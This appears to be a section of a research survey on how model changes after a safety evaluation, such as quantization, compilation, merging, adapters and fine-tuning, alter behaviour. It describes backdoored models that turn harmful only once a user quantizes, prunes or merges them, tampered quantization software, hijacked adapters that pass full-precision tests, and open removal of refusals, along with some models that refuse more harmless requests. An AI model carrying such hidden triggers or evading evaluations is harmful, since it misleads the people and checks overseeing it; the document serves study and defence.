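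The software that runs a model can also change its answers, partly because computers round the results of their calculations. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them in that order, it rounds to 1.00 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. Compilation speeds a model up partly by reordering and combining steps like these. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* that the same weights can give different answers before and after compilation, and that an attacker can exploit this.

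Software may also round a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while running. Tran and Yu tested the effects of rounding with five adapters on a model of 9 billion weights, comparing the probabilities that two copies of the same adapted model gave to the next token. When one copy used 8-bit base weights and the other 16-bit ones, the copies differed 12 to 21 times as much as two 16-bit copies did. When both used the same 8-bit weights but one also rounded its activations, they still differed 6 to 14 times as much. Two models with identical weights can therefore behave differently, though these multiples don't measure whether a user would notice.

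Not every change around the weights needs to count as a modification. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a hosted model by its provider, price, speed, reliability and the length of text it accepts, among other things. That definition is sensible for a customer choosing between providers, but a price rise can't make a model more willing to help with a cyberattack. A shorter text limit could matter, though, if the software then dropped the oldest part of a conversation, including the operator's instructions.

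### Any change in behaviour

A safety evaluation measures a model's behaviour, but not every difference in its answers can count as a modification, because an unchanged model's answers also vary. Helcig and colleagues report that the scores of unquantized models vary by about 1% from run to run at the settings their developers recommend.

They therefore distinguish two weaker kinds of sameness. A quantized model is "task-lossless" if its benchmark scores stay within the original's normal variation. It is "distribution-lossless" if the probabilities it gives to the next token are practically indistinguishable from the original's. To measure this, they use the expected acceptance rate:

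$$\mathrm{EAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} \min\big(p_i(k),\, q_i(k)\big)$$

Here $p_i(k)$ and $q_i(k)$ are the probabilities that the original and the quantized model give to token $k$ at position $i$ of a sample text. If the original gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the quantized model gives them 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03, the sum at that position is 0.87 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.97, so the two models could agree on the token at most 97% of the time. Helcig and colleagues' threshold for a distribution-lossless model is an average of 0.99.

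Their method preserved benchmark scores with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, but reaching the stricter threshold took 5 to 6 bits on average. A model between those levels can match the original's scores while choosing noticeably different words, so equal scores are weak evidence of equal behaviour. Even the stricter threshold of 0.99 is an average, so a model could reach it by agreeing with the original perfectly at 99% of positions and never at the remaining 1%, which might include the first words of its replies to dangerous requests.

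Statistical tests have the same limitation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used one called Model Equality Testing on unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. The test compares two sets of answers to check whether they could plausibly come from the same model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found no significant difference between three services and the official model on a set of mathematics problems. The paper warns that this doesn't certify that the services were faithful, because the test covers only the answers it compares.

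Very sensitive tests have the opposite problem. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compared providers serving nominally the same model and identified the provider from the answers. If any detectable difference counted as a modification, each provider's copy would be a separate modified model, even if the differences had nothing to do with safety.

Behaviour is therefore what matters, but it is a poor basis for classifying changes, because finding out whether it has changed in ways that matter requires the same evaluation that people are deciding whether to run. It is more practical to count any change to the deployed configuration, including the tokenizer, as a modification unless the person making it can show that the model still does the same calculations. Lossless compression meets this standard but quantization doesn't, even at an expected acceptance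 rate of 0.99, though a rate that high is a good reason to expect a new evaluation to give a similar result. Under this rule, even a routine software update counts as a modification, which is a burden for operators who update every week. For most of these updates, a brief comparison of answers before and after is probably a proportionate response.

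## When attackers act and when their changes take effect

Under the previous section's rule, a user who downloads a model and quantizes it has modified it. In several published attacks, that user is the victim, and the attacker finished altering the model before anyone evaluated it. The timing criterion sorts changes by date, so how it classifies these attacks depends on whether it uses the date of the attacker's change or the user's.

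### Planting, evaluation and activation

Planting is the moment an attacker makes the change that will later cause harm. Activation is the moment the harmful behaviour becomes present in the model that somebody runs. The last safety evaluation can fall before both, after both or between them.

Suppose an attacker alters a model in February and publishes it. In March a company tests and approves the 16-bit version, and in April an employee quantizes it to fit a smaller machine. If the attacker designed the model to turn harmful when quantized, the attacker planted the harmful behavior in February and the employee activated it in April, so the model behaved well in the March test.

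Activation can happen before anyone is harmed. A model with an ordinary backdoor contains the harmful behaviour from the moment someone loads it, even if nobody types the trigger for a year. Dardini and colleagues contrast such models, which researchers call sleeper agents, with models that turn harmful when quantized. Evaluators who miss a sleeper agent might find it with more varied prompts. Better prompts won't help much if the harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, because the evaluators tested the model before it was quantized.

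### Models that turn harmful when users quantize them

By 2021 researchers had shown that quantization could activate hidden behaviour in image classifiers. *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, published by Egashira, Vero and colleagues in 2024, extended the idea to language models. In their scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a public model and uploads it at full precision, here 32 bits per weight. The attacker can study common quantization software but can't change it, and has no control over the model after the upload. A user then downloads the model and quantizes it locally.

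They tested five models with 1 to 7 billion weights. In one experiment, they measured how often four of the models wrote code without certain security flaws.

| Model | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |

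At full precision, three of the four altered models wrote secure code more often than the originals, so a user who compared them on security would probably have chosen the altered version. Their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the originals'. The same altered models also turned harmful when quantized with two common 4-bit methods. Anyone who repeated the full-precision test would have got the same reassuring result, so an honest evaluation would have helped the attacker.

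This attack requires the attacker to know or guess which quantization method users will choose. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an insider, who works for a supplier and knows the method, from an outsider, who publishes a model without knowing it. They altered two translation models so that their English-to-Ukrainian translations would swap friend and foe in military messages, turning "enemy" into "ally". At 16 bits, neither model swapped any of the test terms. After quantization with the method the attack targeted, NLLB-200 swapped 55.96% of them at 8 bits and 82.27% at 4 bits, while M2M100 swapped 83.32% at 8 bits and 85.02% at 4 bits.

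The outsider did much worse. In a further experiment, the researchers built the attack for 8 bits and then quantized the models in other ways. M2M100's rate fell from 86.44% at 8 bits to 5.46% with a 4-bit method called NF4. NLLB-200 kept a rate of 46.33% with NF4 but fell to 5.12% with two other 4-bit methods. A user could therefore escape the attack, but only by happening to choose a method the attacker hadn't planned for.

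Dardini and colleagues used artificial messages, which may have made the swap easier to learn, and small models of about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. At 8 bits, the altered models lost about 6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. A careful user might notice the loss but blame it on compression. In a second experiment, two language models, each with a billion weights, wrote summaries with a more right-wing slant after quantization, by up to 0.33 on a classifier's scale from 0 to 1. The slant mostly disappeared with a quantization method the attack hadn't targeted.

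### One altered model, thirteen ways to activate it

*All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), from the same ETH Zurich group as the 2024 study, largely removes the attacker's need to guess how a user will change a model. The researchers aimed to make a single altered model that would turn harmful after any common change. They tested 13 changes: five ways of quantizing a model, five ways of pruning it (deleting weights or whole layers to save memory) and three ways of merging it with another model.

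The researchers made three altered versions of each of four target models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, which have roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. After the user changed the model, the first version was meant to stop refusing harmful requests, the second to mention McDonald's in its answers, and the third to switch to Chinese whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. The third is a backdoor that doesn't exist until the user has changed the model, so even an evaluator who knew the phrase would have had little chance of finding it beforehand.

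This gives 156 combinations of model, behaviour and change, and in 137 of them the model showed the intended behaviour in at least 20% of the test answers. A count of the published results gives 57 successes out of 60 for quantization, 33 out of 36 for merging and 47 out of 60 for pruning. Most of the pruning failures came from two methods that remove whole layers.

Twenty percent is a low threshold, although many combinations scored above 90%. In the refusal experiment, an answer counted as a success if another AI model judged that it was not a refusal, which is a weaker test than whether it would be useful to a criminal. Before the user changed them, the altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B showed the unwanted behaviour at most 6% of the time. The altered Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 13% of harmful requests, compared with 11% for the unaltered model, so the difference would have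 been hard to notice.

The result also depended on details that users rarely think about. With GPTQ at 4 bits, the altered Llama mentioned McDonald's in 16% of answers when the software tuned its rounding on one collection of sample text, and in 82% to 95% with three others. At 8 bits, it did so in only 3%. Zhan and colleagues also tried six compression methods they hadn't targeted, and five activated the behaviour in at least 96% of answers. An attacker now depends less on luck than in Dardini and colleagues' experiments, at least with 4-bit files, which home users often choose.

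Fine-tuning could also activate the behaviour, although the attack wasn't designed for it. When the researchers trained the altered Llama further on ordinary encyclopedia text, it began mentioning McDonald's in 71% of answers within 100 training steps, and the Chinese backdoor worked 93% of the time. Training on programming examples never produced the McDonald's behaviour at the points they checked, and it activated the backdoor in at most 14% of tests before the effect faded. They don't know what kind of training text makes the difference. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on harmless data may therefore activate an attack without quantizing or merging the model.

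### Models that turn harmful when merged

Zhan and colleagues mention earlier merging attacks on image models but write that, "to our knowledge", nobody had demonstrated one on language models. At least two earlier studies contradict this.

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2025) describes an attack called MergeBackdoor. The attacker prepares several models that each look harmless, and the backdoor appears when a user merges them. The researchers tested the attack on image models, the text classifier BERT and a large language model, using 12 datasets in all. The backdoor worked no more often than random guessing before merging, but its success rate reached nearly 100% in the merged model.

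In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe TrojanMerge, a similar attack aimed at refusals. They altered two chat models from each of three families and merged each pair. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Family | Two originals, each alone | Originals merged | Two altered models, each alone | Altered models merged |
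|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1%, 8.1% | 1.9% | 26.3%, 29.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0%, 1.9% | 3.1% | 23.3%, 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0%, 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.1%, 26.2% | 85.4% |

Merging the originals did little harm, so the large rise in the last column comes from the alterations. The paper describes the altered models' scores as comparable to the originals', but three of the six were more than 20 percentage points higher. Anyone who compared the altered Llama 2 models with the originals would have seen that something was wrong. All six altered models also lost between 5 and 16 points on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The attack is therefore only partly hidden before activation, and for Llama 2 the merge mostly made an existing problem much worse.

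The merged scores are also close to the best an attacker could get, because the researchers tried different values for any settings a merging method left open and reported the most harmful result. The attack works best when the two models contribute about equally to the merge. For Mistral, the harmful share fell to 46.9% when one model contributed 90%.

The TrojanMerge paper also claims that no earlier work had examined models that look harmless alone but become dangerous when merged, which overlooks MergeBackdoor. It does cite Merge Hijacking, a 2025 attack that puts a backdoor into a language model before a merge. Merge Hijacking is weaker evidence against Zhan and colleagues' claim because its backdoor may already work before the merge.

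A narrower version of the claim may still be true. MergeBackdoor and TrojanMerge need the user to merge models that the attacker prepared together, which a stranger choosing from a public site is unlikely to do. Zhan and colleagues altered only one model and merged it with models that other people had published. With four different partners, the altered Llama mentioned McDonald's in 90% to 99% of answers. An attack that needs the user to download only one altered model is a more realistic threat, and none of the earlier studies discussed here had shown one on a language model.

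### Conversion software that adds a backdoor

An attacker can also leave the original model alone and compromise the software that quantizes it. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called QURA. A developer sends a clean model and a small sample of data to an online service, or runs the model through an open-source tool. The attacker has tampered with the rounding code, so the quantized model contains a backdoor. The attacker may be a criminal who slipped code into a public package or a dishonest employee of the service, and does not need to be involved in training the model. As evidence that such routes exist, the paper cites an attack on the Python software supply chain that affected more than 170,000 users, though that attack did not involve quantization.

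They tested QURA on three image classifiers and on BERT, used here only to classify text. At 4 bits, the image classifiers gave inputs with the trigger the attacker's chosen label in 78% to 100% of cases, and BERT did so in 85% to 100%. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed within about 2 percentage points of ordinary quantization, and in some cases improved. The attack was weaker at 8 bits. It worked in 35% of cases for one image classifier and in 71% for BERT on film reviews, but BERT's accuracy on normal reviews fell from 90% to 63%, which a developer would notice.

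Some of the high rates are less striking when compared with the original models' results. On one of BERT's tasks, the clean model already gave the attacker's chosen answer to 49% of the inputs with the trigger, and the attack raised this to almost 100%. The experiments also don't show that the method works on models that write text. Li and colleagues' study of hijacked adapters cites a 2026 attack, LLMQuA, that injects a backdoor while a language model is being quantized.

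In this attack, the conversion tool plants the backdoor and activates it at the same time. The attacker may have tampered with the tool months earlier, perhaps before the developer tested the model. The timing criterion still uses the date of the conversion, because until then the model had no backdoor for a test to find.

In the scenario Chen and colleagues describe, the developer checks the quantized model before using it. If that check only confirms that the model still works, it isn't a safety evaluation, so the tampering came after the last one. If the developer instead repeats the full safety evaluation on the quantized file, the timing criterion places the tampering in development, even though the evaluation might not detect the backdoor.

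### Adapters that pass a test at full precision

Li and colleagues' own attack, QHijack-LoRA, exploits the mismatch described earlier, in which a company tests an adapter on a full-precision base and then serves it on a 4-bit copy. The attacker supplies the adapter but doesn't tamper with the base or know how the company will quantize it. The adapter behaves well in the company's test, but on the 4-bit copy it produces the decisions the attacker chose.

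They tried three tasks, each starting from a published adapter. They meant the hijacked moderation adapter to label requests in a forbidden category as safe, the financial adapter to label bad news as neutral, and the third to call the wrong software function when a user asked for a particular one. The table shows how often each did so.

| Task | Base model | Full precision | Five 4-bit methods | An 8-bit method |
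|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.33% | 47.67% to 94.00% | 12.20% |
| Financial news | Mistral-7B | 1.33% | 94.33% to 100% | 15.67% |
| Function calling | Qwen3-4B | 0% | 88.00% to 97.60% | 12.05% |

At full precision, the unaltered adapters made the same mistakes at almost the same rates as the hijacked ones, so there was almost nothing to tell them apart. At 4 bits, the unaltered adapters made these mistakes in no more than 10% of cases. For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary malicious adapter with no link to quantization. It made the attacker's decisions 94% to 99.67% of the time at full precision, so the company's test would have caught it.

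The attack weakened when the company's settings differed from those the attacker had prepared for. With the untried settings that weakened it most, the rate fell to 24.67% for the moderation adapter and 32.80% for the function-calling adapter. In six tests with three other 4-bit toolkits, the rates ranged from 40% to 78%. The 8-bit rates were only modestly above those of the honest adapters, which were at most 6.67%, so the attack mainly threatens 4-bit deployments.

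Merging the adapter into the full-precision base before quantizing the merged model lowered the average rate across the five 4-bit methods from 75% to 54% for moderation and from 99% to 43% for financial news. For function calling, the rate fell to 1.6% with one method but stayed at 98.4% with another.

Whether the attacker's change came after the last evaluation depends on which evaluation is meant. The base model's developer tested the base before the company added the adapter, so relative to that test the adapter is a later modification, and the timing criterion places it in packaging. The company's own test covered the adapter, and only the quantization came after that test. Under the earlier suggestion to use the evaluation that the person running the model relies on, the company's test is the relevant one, and the company itself made the only change after it.

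If the company had never tested the combination, the adapter would be an untested addition to an approved model, and even the crude malicious adapter would have worked. An attacker has reason to use the more elaborate attack only because the company does test the combination, but at the wrong precision.

### Openly removing a model's refusals

Some people openly change approved models. They download an open-weight model that its developer tested and released, remove its refusals and publish the result, often with a word such as "uncensored" in the name. The published file already complies with harmful requests, so the change takes effect as soon as it is made, after the developer's evaluation. Anyone who runs refusal tests on the new file will find the change.

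A model whose refusals have been removed doesn't quite fit the rule that the last evaluation is the one the user relies on. Someone who chooses a model because it doesn't refuse isn't relying on a test of its refusals. The people who rely on the developer's test are mostly others, such as regulators, hosting companies and members of the public whom a user might harm. For them, the developer's test is the last evaluation, and someone removed the refusals after it. The timing criterion therefore works here, as long as it covers people who depend on an evaluation without running the model themselves.

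A developer can anticipate this kind of change, since it requires no special technique. OpenAI tried to do so when it assessed how well its gpt-oss models resisted tampering, as described earlier. Such a test can be informative about an uncensored version that somebody later publishes, even though it doesn't cover that exact file. If the developer measured what the model could do with its refusals removed, the result should still roughly hold for the published version, whereas a score for how often the original model refuses would no longer apply.

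An investigator may not be able to tell from a model's behaviour why it complies with harmful requests. A model that no longer refuses after quantization could be an uncensored version that someone forgot to label, one of Zhan and colleagues' altered models, or a model that nobody tampered with but that compression damaged. To tell these apart, the investigator would need the full-precision parent and a record of who changed what. The parent's behaviour would be the most useful clue. If it refuses normally, nobody openly removed its refusals before quantization, but the investigator would still have to find out whether the loss was deliberate.

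### Which of these changes came after the last evaluation

The phrase "modification after the last evaluation" describes the attacker's act both when someone compromises the conversion software and when someone openly removes refusals. Timing can't separate these cases, although one is secret sabotage and the other is a public choice. When an attacker publishes a model that turns harmful later, the phrase describes only what the innocent user did. With the hijacked adapter, the attacker's modification comes after the base developer's test but not after the company's.

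A taxonomy based on timing has to specify whether it sorts attacks by when the attacker plants a change or by when the change takes effect. Sorting by planting would put a model that turns harmful when quantized in the development stage, where someone worried about downloading and quantizing models might not look. Sorting by activation would put it in the packaging stage, where the user can still respond by testing the quantized file, but the recorded date would be when an innocent person quantized the model. Recording both dates avoids the problem but makes the classification less tidy.

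| Kind of attack | Order of events | Who changes the model after the last evaluation | Does the phrase describe the attacker's act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model that activates later | Planting, evaluation, activation | A user, by quantizing, pruning, merging or fine-tuning it | No, it describes the user's act |
| Compromised conversion software | Evaluation, then planting and activation together | The attacker, through the software | Yes, unless someone runs a safety evaluation on the converted file |
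| Hijacked adapter tested only at full precision | Evaluation of the base, adapter added, evaluation of the combination, activation | The company, by quantizing the base | In part: the adapter came after the base's evaluation but before the combination's |
| Open removal of refusals | Evaluation, then planting and activation together | The person who removes the refusals | Yes |

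## Safety losses from ordinary compression, merging and fine-tuning

A tested model can stop refusing harmful requests even when everyone who handles it is honest. People who quantize a model often check that it still writes good answers, and may then assume it is as safe as the original. Several researchers tested this assumption in 2026, and their results differ widely.

### Fifty-one versions of six models

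*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether quality is a proxy for safety across 51 combinations of model and format. The six models were Phi-2, Mistral 7B, and two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The formats included GGUF files from 16 bits down to about 2 bits per weight, and 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods that run sample text through a model to decide how to round its weights.

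Kadadekar tested each combination on 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The quality measures included BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), common misconceptions and multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. The baseline for each version was the 16-bit model or, if there was none, the most precise version available.

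The study calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
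| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3-bit GGUF | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.39 | −12.27 |

Anyone who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine, and in five cases the compressed model scored higher than the original. A 2-bit version of Mistral 7B narrowly missed the definition, with a quality loss of 2.12 points and a refusal loss of 11.36.

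Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ versions, and Kadadekar tested only 11 such versions. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B also became less safe, but their quality collapsed too, so an ordinary check would have caught them. By elimination, the two versions of Qwen2.5 7B appear to be the only ones of the 11 that passed the study's deployment checks. Refusal rates changed little in the 5-bit GGUF files, by at most 2.73 points in any of the six models according to an AI judge. The maximum change was the same for the 4-bit GGUF files, although one of the six failed the deployment checks.

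The size of the losses depends on how refusals are counted. The table uses the study's direct refusal rate, which is apparently based on matching typical phrases. The study also has a separate rate based on the AI judge's reading of the answers. On one file, phrase matching and the judge differed by 65 points. By the judge's count, the largest change among the GPTQ versions was 51 points, not 68, and no 3-bit GGUF file changed by more than 8.18 points, so the 3-bit Llama in the table would miss the 10-point threshold. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that this changed none of the classifications, which is hard to reconcile with the 3-bit figure. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses exceed 50 points on either count.

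The study is a preprint by a single author, and no person checked the judges' labels. The largest models have about 7 billion weights, and the prompts are single messages in English, so the results may not hold for larger models or longer conversations. Each row describes one converted file, and another person's GPTQ version of the same model could behave differently.

### Stereotypes in compressed models

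Ferrara's opinion article *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (August 2026) gives almost the opposite account of refusals. It reports that compressed models still refuse harmful requests and still choose the unbiased answer to multiple-choice questions. But about a quarter of their answers to open questions contain stereotypes, even though the prompts don't ask for generalisations. One prompt, for example, describes a landlord with several tenants behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. Ferrara concludes that a model can pass every test and still reach users "measurably more biased".

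The measurements behind the article come from Ferrara's paper *QuantiBias* (2026), which mainly covers Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, at several levels of compression.

| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Chooses the unbiased multiple-choice answer | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
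| Volunteers a stereotype, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | Not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Volunteers a stereotype, according to a small Qwen model | Not tested | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Ferrara never ran the open-ended test on the uncompressed 16-bit model, which undermines the article's conclusion. That model may produce stereotypes unprompted just as often. The one-in-four rate comes from a compressed model, and the table doesn't show that compression caused it. The two judges also disagree about whether the rate rises with further compression, and Ferrara calls that rise provisional.

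Ferrara also tested five smaller models, each at 8 bits and at 2 bits. Claude found stereotypes in 20% to 30% of every model's answers, and no model's rate changed by more than the margin of error. Since 8-bit models usually behave much like the originals, this suggests that the stereotypes were mostly there before compression, though Claude judged only 60 answers per version. In a separate test, the main model continued text, and the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% at 5.2 bits to 23.0% at 2.8 bits. This is better evidence that heavy compression increases bias, but the baseline was again a compressed model.

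Ferrara measured the size of each file and found that the one labelled 4-bit used 5.2 bits per weight and the one labelled 2-bit used 2.8, because the software keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. The labels therefore overstate how much the model has been compressed, although the article claims that they understate it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about refusals comes from testing different formats. All of Kadadekar's largest losses were in AWQ or GPTQ versions, and Ferrara's tables include neither format. On GGUF files of about 4 or 5 bits, the studies found that refusals barely change.

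Kadadekar and Ferrara still disagree about 2-bit files, where Kadadekar's judge found changes of up to 16.36 points and Ferrara found none. The most likely reason is the models, since Ferrara's is newer and about four times the size of Kadadekar's largest. Ferrara's 2-bit file also uses 4.5 bits for the weights that affect the output most directly. The tests may also matter, because Ferrara's refusal figures are for openly harmful requests, which are the easiest to recognise.

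The findings on stereotypes don't conflict. Kadadekar used only multiple-choice questions to test for bias, and Ferrara also found that those scores hold steady.

Ferrara offers an explanation of why some behaviours survive compression better than others. It again turns on the margin between the model's preferred response and the alternative. Rounding disturbs the scores, and the size of the disturbance roughly doubles with each bit removed. If the disturbance acts like random noise, the probability that a response with margin $m$ flips at $b$ bits is

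$$p(b) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma(b)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(b)$ is the typical size of the disturbance and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ at 4 bits. A refusal with a margin of 3 flips about 0.1% of the time, and a borderline response with a margin of 0.5 flips 31% of the time. At 3 bits, $\sigma = 2$ and the probabilities rise to 7% and 40%. Safety training directly teaches a model to refuse obviously harmful requests, which should give those refusals wide margins. It rarely teaches a model to avoid stereotypes in open-ended advice.

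The paper offers this explanation as consistent with the data, not as a proof. The explanation predicts that stereotypes become more common with each bit removed, but Claude's figures are flat between 2.8 and 1.1 bits. It also assumes that rounding errors behave like random noise, and a later experiment casts doubt on that assumption for refusals.

### When rounding makes a model refuse more

Compression doesn't always make a model less cautious. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. At 4 bits, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% at 16 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

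Qwen2.5 3B, by contrast, produced harmful content more often after compression in a test that gave the model the first few words of a compliant reply and let it continue. Kaya took these openings from a copy of the original model with its refusals removed. The 4-bit version continued with harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. When Kaya labelled a sample of the answers by hand, the estimated increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

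Kaya then tested whether any change to the weights as large as the rounding error would have the same effect. If $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the error that rounding adds, one can build models with weights

$$W + aE$$

for different values of $a$. Setting $a = 1$ gives the real quantized model, $a = 0.5$ applies half the error, and $a = -1$ reverses its direction. Kaya also made six versions with random changes of the same size. The table shows the results for Llama, along with what would happen to the weight of 0.62 from earlier examples, which rounding turns into 0.50.

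| Version | The example weight | Change in compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 0.50 | −10.3 points |
| Half the error | 0.56 | −5.8 points |
| Reversed error | 0.74 | +3.7 points |
| Random changes, average of six | Varies | −1.1 points |

The last two results are small enough to be chance, but both differ clearly from the first. The direction of the change depended mainly on the particular rounding errors. Two people who quantize the same model with different software introduce different errors, so either version may become more cautious or less cautious.

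Both studies of refusals tested Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that its refusals fell by 22.73 points with AWQ and 20.91 with GPTQ. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ version behaved much like the original and the GPTQ version complied 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts and different quantization software, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Still, a result for one AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B evidently doesn't apply to all AWQ versions of the model.

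Kaya and Kadadekar agree more closely on the gentler formats. After correcting for the number of tests, Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit version, or in the 4-bit GGUF files of the two models that had changed in other formats. Kaya's study is also small, covering only three models. Kaya was its sole author and the only person who labelled answers by hand.

### Fine-tuning for ordinary purposes

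Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. One explanation from earlier research is that the first few words of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses. Training on examples that always begin with a helpful answer may therefore make the model less likely to begin with a refusal.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used 15 public benchmarks to compare models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face with the official safety-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. They report that Llama's fine-tuned versions lost an average of 4.9 points on a 100-point safety score. However, the eight models in that average include one whose maker deliberately removed its refusals and Meta's own Llama release from before safety training. The Qwen group includes a model trained on harmful examples.

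The table leaves those three out. Higher scores are better in every column, so a negative number means the fine-tuned model did worse than the official one.

| Fine-tuned model | Purpose | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama APIGen | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Llama Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
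| Llama Vikhr | Following instructions step by step | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama CyberXP | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Llama code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama Aegis | Conversation, trained on safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| Qwen FC | Using tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |
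| Qwen DynaGuard | Checking content against rules | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |

Six of the nine became less safe on harmful requests, mostly by a few points. Qwen FC improved by 18.5 points, but largely because it refused more requests of all kinds. It accepted about 17% of the harmless test requests, compared with 46% for the official model.

The large loss for Aegis is surprising for a model trained on safety data, and fine-tuning may not be the cause. Han and Takahashi also measured how far part of each model's weights lay from those of the official Llama. Aegis and code-instruct were both 18.3% away, the same distance as Meta's release from before safety training, while the other four Llama models in the table were within 4%. The makers of Aegis and code-instruct probably started from that earlier release, in which case the models never had the refusals they seem to have lost. The last evaluation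 of their parent model would then be a test of the earlier release. Sushi-Coder is a clearer case of loss, since its weights stayed within 2% of the official Qwen model's.

These scores are imprecise. Three AI judges labelled about 276,000 answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of them, so differences of a point or two mean little. Han and Takahashi also chose well-documented models for variety, so their sample can't show how often fine-tuning weakens safety across Hugging Face. They tested some larger models too, but those groups again mix ordinary fine-tunes with deliberately uncensored ones.

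### Merging harmless models

There is much less evidence on merging. Han and Takahashi's audit covered fine-tuned models and adapters but not merges. Merges are also rarer, and in January 2026 Han and Takahashi counted 845 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on Hugging Face and 25 merges.

The TrojanMerge study, described in the previous section, also merged three pairs of unaltered chat models as a control. The worst result relative to the parents was for Llama 3, where the merged model scored 1.2 points above the more harmful parent. Three pairs are too few to support a general rule, and both models in each pair were ordinary chat models, so no merge combined a safe model with an unsafe one.

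Merging a cautious chat model with a specialised model that rarely refuses can produce a model that complies where the cautious one refused. In the earlier toy example, a model with a weight of 0.62 refuses because its score, $3w$, is above 1.6. One with a weight of 0.30 scores 0.90 and complies. An equal average has a weight of 0.46 and a score of 1.38, so it complies. If the cautious model contributes 80%, the weight is 0.556 and the score is 1.668, so the merged model refuses. A real model has billions of interacting weights, so nobody can calculate the result this way, but the example shows why testing one parent is a poor guide to how the merged model will behave.

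### Quality scores and the reach of an evaluation

Quality scores are not a reliable substitute for a new safety evaluation. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure and found that, in all 36 pairs, some models became safer as quality rose while others became less safe. An average over all the models can therefore suggest a link that is wrong for a particular model. Measurements of the models' internal workings, such as how far compression had shifted the pattern of activity associated with refusal, also couldn't separate the dangerous versions from the others.

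The other studies found similar mismatches between changes in general ability and changes in safety. With Kaya's half-size rounding error, Llama's predictions on ordinary text barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. At 1.1 bits, Ferrara's main model lost 7 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning but still refused as often as before. Among the fine-tuned models, Vikhr's general ability fell by 5.4 points while its safety score rose by 6.2.

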